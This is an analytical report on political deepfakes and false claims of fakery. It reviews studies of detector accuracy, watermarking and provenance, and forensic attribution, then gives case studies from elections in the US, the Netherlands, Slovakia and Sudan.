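Schiff and colleagues collected their data before most people could make a convincing fake video. In their experiments, false denials were less effective against video, and they think this was partly because people regard video as hard to fake, a belief that has less basis now. In a plain-language summary, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), they suggested that false deepfake claims might become more effective as people become more aware of the technology.

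The earlier rule for revising beliefs shows how large the change could be. Suppose that a denial doubles the odds that a video is fake, in any year. A viewer who thinks that 2% of embarrassing videos are fake would put the chance at about 4% after the denial, while one who starts at 30% would move to 46%. With the higher starting belief, a denial that was useless in 2021 could leave a voter close to undecided.

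TechBuzz News (2026) reports a Utah Valley University study in which nearly 60% of participants who watched a deepfake thought it was real and only 16% identified it as fake, significantly worse than in the university's 2024 study. Democrats, Republicans and independents all had detection rates between 15% and 19%. The deepfakes changed opinions as much as the authentic videos did.

If most people still take a fake video for real, it does not follow that false denials now work against video, because a liar needs people to distrust everything they see. The most important measure of the liar's dividend is how many more people reject a genuine video when the politician calls it fake than when the politician says nothing. Grohmann and colleagues' participants were undecided about Phelan's real clip in 2024, which suggests that doubt was already high, at least among German students judging a stranger.

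False denials should still work better than silence against written stories, because they did in both 2021 and 2022 and people have always known that written stories can be false. Partisans will probably also remain ready to doubt their own side's scandals, since better fakes give them a better excuse. The finding that video protected the truth against false denials is the most likely to be out of date. Hameleers and colleagues' participants may also have recognized the fakes by their visual glitches, imperfect voice imitations and very uncharacteristic statements. A more convincing fake might do more harm, or a fact-check might matter more because viewers would not already suspect the video.

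Hale's clip is audio, and none of the experiments on false denials tested audio alone. Listeners can't check lip movements, so a false denial might work better against a genuine audio recording than against a video. However, Barari and colleagues found no sign that people are warier of audio: their fake scandal deceived 44% of those who heard it and 42% of those who saw the deepfake video. A new experiment could settle the question by pairing current audio and video with each of the responses that earlier studies tested separately: silence, an apology, a flat denial, a claim that nobody can know what is real, and a claim that the other side made it.

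## Tests of what forensic attribution can establish

The researchers who tested false denials knew which recordings were genuine. Officials with Hale's clip would have to determine whether it is genuine and, if it is fake, look for whoever made it. A detector classifies the file in seconds. Identifying the customer who cloned the voice requires records from the voice-cloning company and usually a court order, and analysts looking for a state sponsor may still be unsure after a year.

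### Whether the file is synthetic

Developers build a detector by showing a neural network many genuine and synthetic files and adjusting it until it can tell them apart. The network mostly picks up faint regularities in pixels or sound that people do not notice. When a user submits a new file, the software typically cuts it into pieces, such as the frames of a video, gives each piece a score between 0 and 1, and averages the scores. If the average is above a threshold, often 0.5, the software labels the file "fake". Many of these tools are free or cheap, so a campaign, a newspaper or a voter could test Hale's clip on the first evening.

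The regularities differ between generators, and platforms erase some of them when they compress a file. Developers learned how much this matters from Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that circulated on social media that year. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports that three open-source detectors that researchers had retuned for the collection were right 61% to 69% of the time, and the best commercial one 82%. Castaneda and colleagues later raised one of the open-source methods to 81% by choosing better training settings.

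Newer tests include material closer to Hale's case. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 232 images and 173 videos that people had shared on social media since 2018. Most were political deepfakes, and some were genuine. They tried nine commercial tools on the images. The best, Reality Defender, was right 93.5% of the time, and four were right less than 65% of the time. Several companies that sell such tools advertise accuracy above 98%.

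Even the higher accuracy scores can mislead, because most of the images and videos were fake. About 86% of the images were fake, so a program that always answered "fake" would have been right 86% of the time, and only four of the nine tools beat it. On the videos, always answering "fake" would have scored 82%, while the three commercial tools that Lin and colleagues tried scored between 45% and 77%.

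Researchers report a detector's *AUC*, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The best academic detectors reached about 75% on the images and 74% on the videos. Three detectors from a completed US defence research programme scored between 30% and 57% on the images, which is close to or worse than guessing.

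*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) ran 36 detectors, five of them commercial, on a deliberately harder set of 79 fake and 21 genuine images, most of them small and heavily compressed.

| Tool | Fakes caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 99% | 3 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | 84% | 2 of 21 |
| TruthScan | 35% | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | 30% | 0 of 21 |
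| Sightengine | 25% | 0 of 21 |

Hive caught 30% of the fakes here and about 81% of the fake images in Lin and colleagues' collection, so a detector's accuracy depends heavily on which images it is tested on. Its AUC on the hard images was 90%, which means it usually ranked fakes above genuine images, but its threshold was too high to flag most of them. A user who sees only the verdict cannot notice this. One open-source detector had the opposite fault, flagging 19 of the 21 genuine images as fake even though it was right 81% of the time overall.

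The hardest fakes in the set were genuine photographs in which a phone's AI tools had changed one small area. The labels "real" and "fake" describe such pictures poorly, and more recordings will be like them as people edit with AI by default.

Video detectors have the most trouble with new generators. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov et al., 2026) tested nine detectors on 271 real clips and 2,420 five-second clips of a person speaking in public, generated by seven recent video models. All nine detectors were trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. One detector's AUC fell to 50%, from 94% on an earlier set of face swaps, and the best of the nine reached 70%. Developers can catch up by retraining a detector, but only once they have the right samples. Retraining the best detector on clips from a single new generator raised its AUC above 93% on three of the four commercial video models,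 while retraining it on clips from either of two other generators left its average AUC about the same or lowered it.

None of these tests included sound, and Hale's clip is audio only. Shin, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems*, found that further training of a voice model made its speech harder for existing detectors to catch, although no detector was used in the training. When they adapted a detector to the new output, its *equal error rate* (the error rate at the setting where it misses fakes as often as it flags genuine speech) fell from 19.4% to 7.5% on another set of recordings. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) note in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that audio is a hard case even for specialists because languages, accents, recording quality and compression vary so much.

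Many voters would ask a chatbot whether an image or video is AI-generated. Some chatbots can detect this fairly well. In Lin and colleagues' test, GPT-5 had an AUC of 97% on political images and 85% on videos. But NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok disclosed that they couldn't detect AI content in only 2.5%, 10% and 13% of its tests, respectively.

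### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that 2% of the clips circulating on a platform are synthetic, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips. Out of 10,000 clips, 200 are synthetic, and the detector flags 180 of those. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 genuine clips, so only 27% of the 670 flagged clips are synthetic.

This detector classifies about 95% of all clips correctly, and its maker could honestly advertise that figure. But a journalist who took it to mean that a flagged clip is 95% likely to be fake would be mistaken, because almost three in four flagged clips are real. A flag multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by 18, the ratio of the 90% detection rate to the 5% false positive rate, but those odds start at only 1 to 49. A pass is more reliable, since only 20 of the 9,330 clips that pass are synthetic.

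At the error rates the table gives for Reality Defender on the hard images, the problem is worse, and only 15% of flagged clips would be synthetic. Some tools flagged no genuine images, but they were tested on only 21, too few to show that they never make this mistake. A tool that wrongly flags 13% of genuine images would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 21.

Hale's clip, however, was not picked at random. People have a reason to dispute it, and the share of fakes among disputed recordings in the last days of a campaign must be higher than 2%. If that share were 30%, a flag from the same detector would make forgery 89% likely. A flag from the voice detector that Shin and colleagues started from, which has an error rate of 19.4%, would make it 64% likely, and a flag from the adapted one 84%. Nobody knows the true share, so an honest analyst would report a range.

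A second detector helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. In the 2% example, a second flag would then raise the probability from 27% to 87%. But developers often train detectors on the same public collections, and an unusual microphone or a bad phone line could mislead both detectors in the same way, so the second result may add little.

Young and colleagues guess that good detectors could be right about 95% of the time on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They also point out that as detectors improve, people trust them more, so the fakes that slip through do more damage.

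### People as detectors

Shykula and colleagues also showed their clips, without sound, to volunteers, most of them students at technical universities. The volunteers called 52.6% of the synthetic clips and 24% of the genuine ones fake, so a verdict of "fake" from one of them roughly doubles the odds that a clip is synthetic. One generator had started from the opening frame of a real video, and the volunteers called only 25% of its clips fake, so they could not tell them from real footage. These clips were among the easier ones for some detectors to catch, which is a good reason to use both detectors and human reviewers.

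People who discuss a file together may judge whether it is AI-generated better than people working alone. Members of the Reddit community r/RealOrAI debate whether AI made the pictures and videos posted there. Some posters already know the answer and give it to a bot, which publishes it with the community's verdict after 12 hours. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, Elmas (2026) found that the community was right on 72.3% of 285 such posts. Calling every post real would have been right on 58%.

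Members mistook 55 genuine posts, a third of the genuine material, for AI and missed 24 fakes. The odds of mistaking a genuine post for AI rose by about 16% a month over the year, while members got somewhat better at catching fakes and overall accuracy hardly changed. This looks more like growing suspicion than growing skill, and that suspicion adds to the liar's dividend.

About 70% of the comments that gave reasons mentioned something visible, such as odd hands or a strange background. Only 3.9% reported tracing the file to its source, for example with a reverse image search, but 20.6% of the bot's summaries of community discussions mentioned this. Elmas infers that one commenter who finds the source can settle a whole thread. The site's rules discourage members from posting answers to the guessing games, so source-checking may be more common where people are trying to find out the truth.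 Source-checking would help little with Hale's clip, which has no earlier source to find unless somebody else recorded the dinner. Elmas reports no result for audio because too few of the verified posts contained it.

### Marks that generators add

Some companies watermark what their generators produce. A file with such a watermark is presumably synthetic, and the watermark can also identify the generator that made it. The software changes the pixels or sound very slightly in a pattern that carries an identifier. A matching decoder can read the identifier, often even after compression, and the identifier usually leads to an entry in the company's database. Decoding takes seconds, but only for people who have the decoder. Some companies keep it for their own staff, some license it to journalists or platforms, and some publish it. In August 2026 Indicator, an online publication about digital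 deception, found public detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of the detectors.

Anyone can check a provenance record without a secret decoder. Under C2PA, the main industry standard, a camera or generator writes a short history of the file and computes a *hash*, a number that changes if anyone alters the file. It then signs both with a secret key. Software can check the signature, look for the signer on a list of trusted signers, and recompute the hash. A file that passes has not changed since it was signed. The accuracy of its history depends on the signer, and Young and colleagues warn that records made on a personal computer deserve much less trust than those made in a well-guarded data centre.

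Young and colleagues add a third method, in which a company stores a compact summary of each file it generates and compares suspect files with the collection. The method can still match a file after small edits, but it also produces false matches, so they would leave it to specialists who review each match by hand.

They then worked out 60 combinations of results that a checker could get by using all three methods together. Only 20 gave high confidence. In these, either the file still carries a valid record whose hash matches, or a watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches. In the other 40, something is missing or does not match, and they advise against showing these results to the public without a clear warning. Young and colleagues expect that a state could remove or forge every kind of mark.

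Marks also disappear without any attack. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a provenance record to eight platforms. All eight stripped the record, and only YouTube told viewers that the video might not be real footage. In October 2025 Indicator reported that five platforms had labelled 169 of its 516 AI-generated test posts. By March 2026, in a smaller test, Indicator found that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Labelling also varied by generator. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's tools, according to a summary by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body.

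Hale's clip would have no mark if a guest secretly recorded her, or if a forger used free software that doesn't add one. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a clip is real or that it is forged.

When a mark survives, it usually identifies a company. California's AI Transparency Act requires a hidden disclosure with details such as the provider's name, the system's version and the date of creation. Young and colleagues mention no requirement to identify the customer. China's rules on synthetic content also require providers to keep logs, which investigators could search for the person who requested the file.

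### Traces that generators leave by accident

Image generators also leave unintended traces in their output. Forensic experts have long matched photographs to individual cameras by the sensor's noise, and similar methods work for AI-generated images. Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, cut each image into squares of 64 by 64 pixels, trained a small network to predict which generator made each square, and averaged the predictions. The method identified the correct generator 98.9% of the time among 25 known generators, and 95.0% of the time on images collected online from 27 generators. It takes about three milliseconds per image and needs no help from the company that built the generator.

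These researchers call the trace a fingerprint, while Microsoft's study uses the same word for stored summaries of files. An investigator can match a stored summary to one particular file, whereas a generator's trace matches everything the generator makes.

The 95% figure also applies only if the true generator is on the list. If there is a 60% chance that it is, a program that must always pick from the list is right at most 57% of the time (95% of 60%). Sharing sites hold hundreds of thousands of open models, most of them modified versions of a few popular ones. Livne and colleagues trained a program on 17 generators, then tested it with images from 10 others added. It often recognised that it had not seen a generator before, but it did worst with modified versions of known models, which it tended to attribute to a related model. *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) likewise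 reports that classifiers with strong results on familiar sources often fail on newly released generators.

Another approach tests whether a suspected generator made an image. Many image generators work on a compressed version of the picture and use a separate component to compress images and rebuild them. In *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) put an image through the suspected generator's component twice. They measured how much it changed each time, separately for coarse and fine detail, because a generator's own images tend to change in a characteristic way.

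Wang and colleagues then tested images that had been through three social platforms. The AUC was 86% with only sample images from the suspected generator, and 97% with samples from the rival generators in the test as well. An older method that reduced the changes to one number held up worse after compression. The test requires access to part of the suspected model, which only the owner has unless the model is open.

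In tests on a laboratory collection of synthetic speech, *Anchoring the Unknown* (2026) reports 99.76% accuracy at identifying which of a set of known voice systems made a clip, and few false matches for clips from unknown systems. A forty-second recording with dinner noise in the background, sent through a messaging app, would be a much harder test.

### Which account, and whose hands

If a voice-cloning company recognises Hale's clip as its own product, its staff can look up the account that ordered it. Online services normally log the time and network address of each request, along with the email address or phone number the customer gave at sign-up. The platform where the clip appeared keeps similar records on the account that posted it. Staff with access can read these records in minutes.

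Outsiders need legal authority to obtain a company's records. In the United States, police can get a customer's basic details with a subpoena, but they need a warrant for the content of private messages. They can also make a company preserve its records for 90 days while they apply. The network address leads them to an internet provider, whose records show which subscriber was using the address at that moment. Mobile networks often put many subscribers behind one address, so investigators may also need the connection's port number and a time accurate to the second. If one of the companies is abroad, a formal request through its government can take months, and some logs will be gone by then.

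Nobody appears to have measured how often such tracing leads to the wrong person. The records identify only a subscription, so the typical mistake is to blame the subscriber for a forgery made by a house guest or somebody who broke into the account. To identify the forger, an investigator needs other evidence, such as the files on a laptop or a witness.

Payment records can help identify the forger. Investigators can trace the card that paid for the voice service to a bank, which has checked its customer's identity. This doesn't work if the forger used a stolen card, a gift card or a free trial. The records may also connect the forger to others, as when a consultant charges the subscription to a campaign.

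If the forger had delivered the clip as a recorded telephone call, investigators could have traced it back through the network. Callers can fake the number on the screen, so investigators rely on carriers' records. The carrier that delivered the call identifies the company that passed it on, and each company does the same until the trace reaches the carrier whose customer placed the call. American rules give each carrier 24 hours to answer, so even a long chain takes only days. Carriers also attach a signed grade to many calls, showing whether they know the customer and know that the customer may use the number, but some give the top grade too freely. Call tracing led investigators to the source of the fake calls made before New Hampshire's 2024 primary.

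### Which sponsor

When the trail stops at a contractor, or a careful foreign operator leaves no usable logs, analysts compare the operation with others. For each incident, they note where the websites are hosted and who registered them, which accounts share the material and at what hours, and whether a script, page template or voice has appeared before. They group incidents that share unusual features, then compare each group with operations whose sponsor is known from other evidence, such as a leaked document or a criminal case. Researchers linked the staged videos of the Russian operation Storm-1516 largely through such repeated features.

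Rarer shared features are stronger evidence of a common operator. If 90% of a group's websites use a certain hosting company, but so do a third of all websites, then a site's use of that company multiplies the odds that it belongs to the group by less than three. A private tracking code that appears on two sites is far stronger evidence, because an unrelated owner would have no reason to copy it except to frame someone. Shared equipment can also belong to a firm that sells influence campaigns to several clients, in which case it identifies the firm but not the client.

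Platforms and intelligence agencies, which hold the private records, are best at forensic attribution. Their work is still slow, and even the EU's foreign service did not attribute most of the incidents it examined. The error rate for the incidents it did attribute is unknown, because the truth about a covert sponsor seldom comes out clearly enough to check the attribution.

The method works poorly on Hale's clip because it is a single recording from an account with eleven followers, which leaves no pattern to compare. If the same cloned voice or sharing accounts appeared in another state's election a month later, analysts might then be able to attribute the clip.

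### How investigators state confidence

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the written standard for American intelligence analysts, assigns probability ranges to words. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, "very likely" 80% to 95%, and "almost certainly" 95% to 99%. *Confidence* separately describes the evidence behind a judgment. High confidence generally means good information from several sources, and low confidence means fragmentary information or doubtful sources. The directive forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

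Ruth's example shows why an attribution needs both a likelihood and a level of confidence. After one report from an agency she trusted, she thought there was a 67% chance that a foreign state was responsible. If ten independent investigations had left her at 67%, one more report would hardly change her estimate. An analyst would call the state's guilt "likely" in both cases but would have more confidence in the second.

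A detector's score is neither a likelihood nor a confidence level. Hive scored most of the fake VendorBench images below 0.5, and it would be wrong to conclude from those scores that the images were more likely genuine than fake.

Analysts can also be very sure which tool made a clip and know almost nothing about who sponsored it. Suppose a watermark proves that Hale's clip came from a popular voice service. Ruth thinks a forger from either campaign would choose this service with probability 0.3, and a foreign state, which has more alternatives, with probability 0.2. Her estimate rises from 70% to 75% for Brandt's side and from 10% to 11% for Hale's own side, and falls from 20% to 14% for a foreign state. Her opinion of the suspects barely changes because all of them could have bought the same subscription.

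Finding a tool that only one group is known to use would change an investigator's mind much more than finding a widely used one. But the tool could leak, and another group could then use it in a false-flag operation to frame the first.

Campaigns tend not to multiply together the probabilities behind an attribution, and a full investigation has more of them to multiply. Investigators might be 95% sure that a clip is synthetic, 90% sure which account produced it if it is, 80% sure who was using the account, and 60% sure that this person worked for a foreign state. Multiplied together, these figures make it only 41% likely that a foreign state forged the clip. A press release that opened with the 95% figure and ended by naming the state would mislead readers even if every number in it were correct.

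Investigators can avoid this by stating a separate judgment for each question. On the second day of Hale's case, they might write that the recording is likely synthetic but that their confidence is low, because they have no original and only one detector suited to compressed speech. They might add that they have no judgment about who made it.

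## Case reports of anonymous fakes and disputed recordings

Hale's clip is invented, so nobody can find out who was right about it, but in some real disputes people eventually did. The six cases below come from four countries. One ended in a confession, one ended in a retraction, and one is still open after three years.

### A robocall from the president's own side

On the weekend before New Hampshire's presidential primary of January 23, 2024, thousands of voters got calls in which a voice like President Biden's urged them to save their votes for November. Biden was not on the ballot because the national Democratic Party had taken away the state's place at the front of the primary calendar, so his supporters were running a write-in campaign. The calls appeared to come from the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state party chair who was helping with the write-in campaign.

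The campaigns of Donald Trump and Dean Phillips, the Minnesota congressman challenging Biden for the nomination, had an obvious motive. Both told reporters that they had nothing to do with the message. State officials accused nobody. The day before the vote, the attorney general's office announced that the voice appeared to be artificial and told voters to disregard the message. Canada's rules allow this kind of warning, which doesn't name a culprit.

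Two weeks after the primary, the attorney general named the Texas companies identified through phone records. On February 23, NBC News reported that a New Orleans magician had made the audio for $150 at the request of Steve Kramer, a political consultant. Kramer was a Democrat who had worked for Phillips on ballot access. He admitted it within days, five weeks after the calls, and said he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI.

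People who blamed Trump for the call were wrong, and those who blamed Phillips were closer only in that his campaign had paid Kramer for other work. The campaign condemned the call, and no public evidence shows that it knew about it in advance. The only evidence of Kramer's motive is his own account.

On February 8, before anyone had publicly named Kramer, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices fall under the existing restrictions on robocalls. It later fined him $6 million over the misleading caller ID, and the carrier Lingo Telecom agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire prosecutors charged him with voter suppression and with impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every count, even though investigators had about as complete an attribution as they could hope for, including a confession. He argued that the state's law did not cover a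 primary the national party had refused to recognize.

### An upside-down flag in Minneapolis

In Oregon, accusers blamed their opponents for altering a video that nobody had altered. Nafisa Fai, a Democrat and Somali immigrant running to chair the Washington County commission, spoke at a community event in Minneapolis on October 10, 2026. On October 15, End Wokeness, an X account with 3.9 million followers, posted a 26-second clip of her speaking in front of an upside-down American flag. Conservative commentators and a member of Congress reposted it, and commenters called for her deportation.

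On October 19 a local newsroom, Oregon Journalism Project, called the clip a deepfake in *Deepfake of Washington County, Oregon, Candidate Goes Viral Nationwide*. The story did not identify a forger, but it described the clip's spread through the "right-wing universe", and a reader would easily have concluded that the forger was part of it. Democrats also decried the supposed deepfake, according to the headline of The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake — then the evidence fell apart* (2026).

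The newsroom withdrew the story a day later. The editors explained in Oregon Journalism Project's *Editor's Note, October 20* that a Fai campaign supporter had given them a different video, in which the flag was the right way up. After readers asked about the conflicting images, the newsroom obtained new ones showing that the flag had been upside down. The Daily Chronicle, in its caption, calls the image the newsroom had published "manipulated".

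The newsroom had some reason to be suspicious. The Washington Post and others had reported that End Wokeness was a source of the false story about Haitian refugees eating pets in Ohio. But that record is mostly evidence about the account's captions, and a misleading caption can accompany genuine footage. In this case, the caption called the event a rally, while an attendee told the newsroom that the speech urged young people to work hard.

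The evidence for a forgery was weaker than it looked. The attendee said that the flag had been the right way up, but also remembered a hundred flags at the event. Fai did not remember checking. The remaining evidence was a clip from a supporter of the candidate it cleared. Gibbs (2026) notes in *Oregon Democrat accused of campaigning in front of upside down flag wins* that Somali TV Minnesota had recorded and broadcast the event, so an independent recording existed from the start.

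Other outlets repeated the mistake. A second Oregon newsroom published the same story on its site on the morning of the retraction (Rosenberg, 2026, *Altered video of Oregon county commissioner candidate goes viral nationwide*). An opinion column, *Axios Whiffs as it Debunks Flag Claim with A.I. ‘Proof’* (Slager, 2026), criticizes the news site Axios for also using the altered image as evidence. A voter who saw all three reports of a deepfake would have seen the same image from the same source each time.

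*Another Somali Politician Appeared With an Upside-Down American Flag* (Curtis, 2026), published on a conservative site, then accused Fai of using AI to hide the flag. Nobody has established who altered the image. The photo credits in the original story named Fai as the source, but the editors' note named a campaign supporter, and Fai has denied sending it. A person who passes on a file may not know it was altered. The Oregon Republican Party claimed only that the image with the flag the right way up might not be authentic, which was correct.

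Fai won by 745 votes after trailing by about 5,000 on election night. The lead changed because of the order in which officials counted the ballots, and this does not show whether the video or the false defense of her affected any votes.

Republicans have made the same mistake about a genuine picture. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had "cheated" by using AI to invent the crowd at one of her rallies. In OPB's *Why false claims that a picture of a Kamala Harris rally* (2024), Mert Bayar, a researcher at the University of Washington, said that believing the claim was "part of a belief system not trusting the other party". Trump's claim was easier to check than the one in Oregon, because thousands of people had been in the crowd and nobody supplied a doctored photograph to support him.

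### Signed and unsigned fakes of one Texas candidate

At least two ads in 2026 used AI-generated versions of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate in Texas. In March, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released an ad of nearly a minute and a half in which an AI version of him narrated his old tweets, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico's words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026). *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes another, by the conservative group Citizens for Sanity, that showed him in a dress singing a *Sound of Music* parody.

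In September the campaign of Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, released its own AI-generated ad. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) reports that the ad was based on real remarks but altered some of the wording. The San Antonio Current describes the synthetic Talarico as reading fake passages from the Bible. Talarico accused Paxton of "lying to the people of Texas", according to the headline of CBS News' interview with him (2026), and said that his own campaign would not use AI in its ads. The groups behind all of these ads had published them openly, so nobody had to investigate who made them, and the dispute was over whether they were fair.

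On October 20, the day after early voting opened, an anonymous X account posted two videos of a man who claimed to be a former pupil of Talarico's and falsely accused him of a sexual assault in 2012. The real former pupil, whose name the account had used, said he was not the man in the video.

The threat intelligence company Graphika took a day to judge with high confidence that the videos came from Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for staged videos, and that they were very likely deepfakes, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026). Researchers at Clemson University agreed about the source. One of them, Darren Linvill, found that accounts sharing the new videos had also shared earlier Storm-1516 material, MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reports. Hany Farid, a deepfake specialist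 at Dartmouth College, thought the video was probably AI-generated.

The operation had used almost the same script two years earlier, when a man posing as a former student made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president. Early reports called that video AI-generated, but according to its entry in the AI Incident Database, further analysis showed that it was a simple impersonation. US intelligence still attributed the video to Storm-1516.

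Talarico's spokesman blamed "the most powerful people in the world" for slandering him with "AI deepfakes, foreign bots, and conspiracy theories". He did not name Paxton, but his statement groups Russian videos with domestic opponents, and a supporter could take it to mean that Russia and those opponents were working together. Shalev (2026), in the newsletter *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, goes further by pairing the video with Elon Musk's donations to Republican groups. Shalev remarks that "Musk's money arrived first", but the order of the two events is not evidence of a connection.

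The public case for Russian authorship is strong, but no insider or court record has confirmed it. It is based on close resemblance and shared accounts, and several teams reached the same conclusion, though they may have relied on some of the same data. A classified US intelligence report that week also described Russian use of AI against candidates. The number of Texans who saw the videos is less certain. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that one post showed more than 1.3 million views, and also relays a Bloomberg finding that another Russian network inflates its view counts with fake engagement.

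X removed the original posts and suspended the accounts for breaking its rules, which it could do without Graphika's finding. Copies were still online a week later.

### Two members of parliament behind a Facebook page

A partisan guess about who was behind an anonymous fake would have served voters well in the Netherlands. In the months before the election of October 29, 2025, an anonymous Facebook page published AI-generated images of Frans Timmermans, leader of the joint Green and Labor list, including one of him under arrest. The page openly supported Geert Wilders, leader of the far-right Party for Freedom, and some of its followers responded with death threats against Timmermans.

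Two days before the vote, the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that two of Wilders's own members of parliament, Maikel Boon and Patrick Crijns, were running the page. Wilders apologized to Timmermans and distanced himself from the images. Timmermans's party said it would go to the police. A false accusation had little time to take hold, because the first prominent accusation came from the reporters who had the evidence.

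The page's politics correctly suggested which camp was behind it, but that camp included well over a million voters. A retired supporter with a free image generator could have left the same clues, so accusing the parliamentary party on that evidence alone would have been unfair. The newspaper supplied the decisive evidence by identifying who controlled the account. The effect of the images is less clear. Timmermans's list lost seats and he resigned as leader on election night, but his party had many other difficulties.

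### The Slovak recording

On September 28, 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, an audio recording spread on Facebook and Telegram. In it, voices like those of Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová discussed rigging the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Šimečka and Tódová immediately called it fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs that it was made with AI. Slovak law bans campaigning in the last 48 hours before an election, which restricted efforts to rebut the recording but did not bind anonymous accounts.

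Many commentators, especially abroad, blamed Russia, and they had reasons to. Progressive Slovakia supported Ukraine, while its main rival, Robert Fico's Smer, wanted to stop sending weapons there. At about the same time, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service accused Washington of interfering in the election. But the recording also suited several Slovak parties, and Slovak political figures helped to spread it. Nobody has published evidence that identifies who made it, and after three years the logs that might have shown this are probably gone.

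Smer won, and the recording became a standard example of a deepfake that changed an election result. In a 2024 article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik dispute this. They argue that focusing on one fake overlooks the distrust and pro-Russian sentiment that were already widespread in Slovakia, and how Slovak politicians fed them. Blaming a foreign forger for the result is also a kind of attribution, and there is less evidence for it than for the recording being fake.

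### Sudan, where few people asked about AI

In March 2024, Jonny Gould posted a fake recording of Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan, and presented it as proof that the general was behind an attack on civilians. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* examined 106 of the most-liked comments and found that 82.1% expressed distrust of the post and 9.4% expressed trust. One commenter instead accused Gould and his "Jewish media friends" of supporting the crimes of the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group at war with the army. No published finding shows who made the recording.

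The study's text gives 10.3% as the share of comments mentioning AI, but this must be a share of labels, because a comment could carry up to three labels and the percentages in the study's table add up to 100. The percentages fit a total of 146 labels on the 87 distrusting comments, with 15 labels for AI. About 14% of all the comments, or 17% of the distrusting ones, therefore mentioned AI. The conclusion still holds, because more than four in five distrusting commenters gave only other reasons.

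The distrusting commenters who believed the audio defended al-Burhan's order to send soldiers into the buildings, arguing, for instance, that the RSF would otherwise bomb them. A fact-check debunking the audio would not have changed their view of the general, because they already thought the order was justified.

In July 2023, during the same war, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that opponents had used AI to fabricate a leaked conversation between him and two others, but investigations found the recording authentic. Of 105 comments on his statement, 91.4% expressed distrust and 1.9% expressed belief. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet produce overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang, which was a sensible argument in 2023 but would be a poor one now.

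A rumor about Hemedti, the RSF's leader, worked better than Ardol's claim. Hemedti was alive, but supporters of the army spread the story that he was dead and that every new video of him was synthetic. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organization, later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after hearing the rumor, and only 52.6% thought the video was real. Ardol needed a hostile public to believe something that helped him, while many of the same people wanted to believe the rumor about Hemedti.

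### First blame against later finding

| Case | First blame | Later finding | Time to the finding | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire, 2024 | None from officials; the Trump and Phillips campaigns both denied it | A Democratic consultant, who confessed | 5 weeks | Whether his stated motive was the real one |
| Oregon, 2026 | Right-wing accounts, by a newsroom and Democrats | The clip was genuine and the image used against it was altered | 5 days after the clip spread, 1 day after the accusation | Who altered the image |
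| Texas videos, 2026 | Powerful interests and "foreign bots", by the target's campaign | Probably Storm-1516 | 1 day | How many real voters saw them |
| Netherlands, 2025 | No prominent accusation before the newspaper's report | Two MPs from a rival party | Months after the page began posting | What effect the images had |
| Slovakia, 2023 | Russia, by commentators | Signs of AI, with no maker identified | None so far | Who made it |
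| Sudan, 2024 | Al-Burhan, by the man who posted it; then that man, by commenters | AI-generated | Not published | Who made it |

Blaming a domestic rival would have been right in the Netherlands, wrong in Oregon, and right or wrong in New Hampshire depending on which rival was blamed. How quickly the source was identified had little to do with the quality of the fake. Researchers traced the Texas videos in a day because they resembled the operation's earlier work, whereas the Slovak recording was a single file with nothing to compare it to.

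### Who makes political AI content

Six cases are too few to show how often a rival is to blame, but counts of political AI content give some idea. American campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, Nieman Lab reported in November, citing Poynter. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. *Fortune* reported that more than 70% of the 220 videos the Wesleyan Media Project had found by October 11 did not disclose the use of AI.

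Treating the 90% as a prior against Republicans for any anonymous fake would be a mistake because, as with Hale's clip, the target already points to the rival's supporters, whichever party uses AI more. The split matters more for judging whether an attack is synthetic. Suppose each party faces 1,000 attack ads, and 90 of those on Democrats use AI but only 10 of those on Republicans do. A Democrat who suspects that an ad against her candidate uses AI is then nine times as likely to be right as a Republican with the same suspicion.

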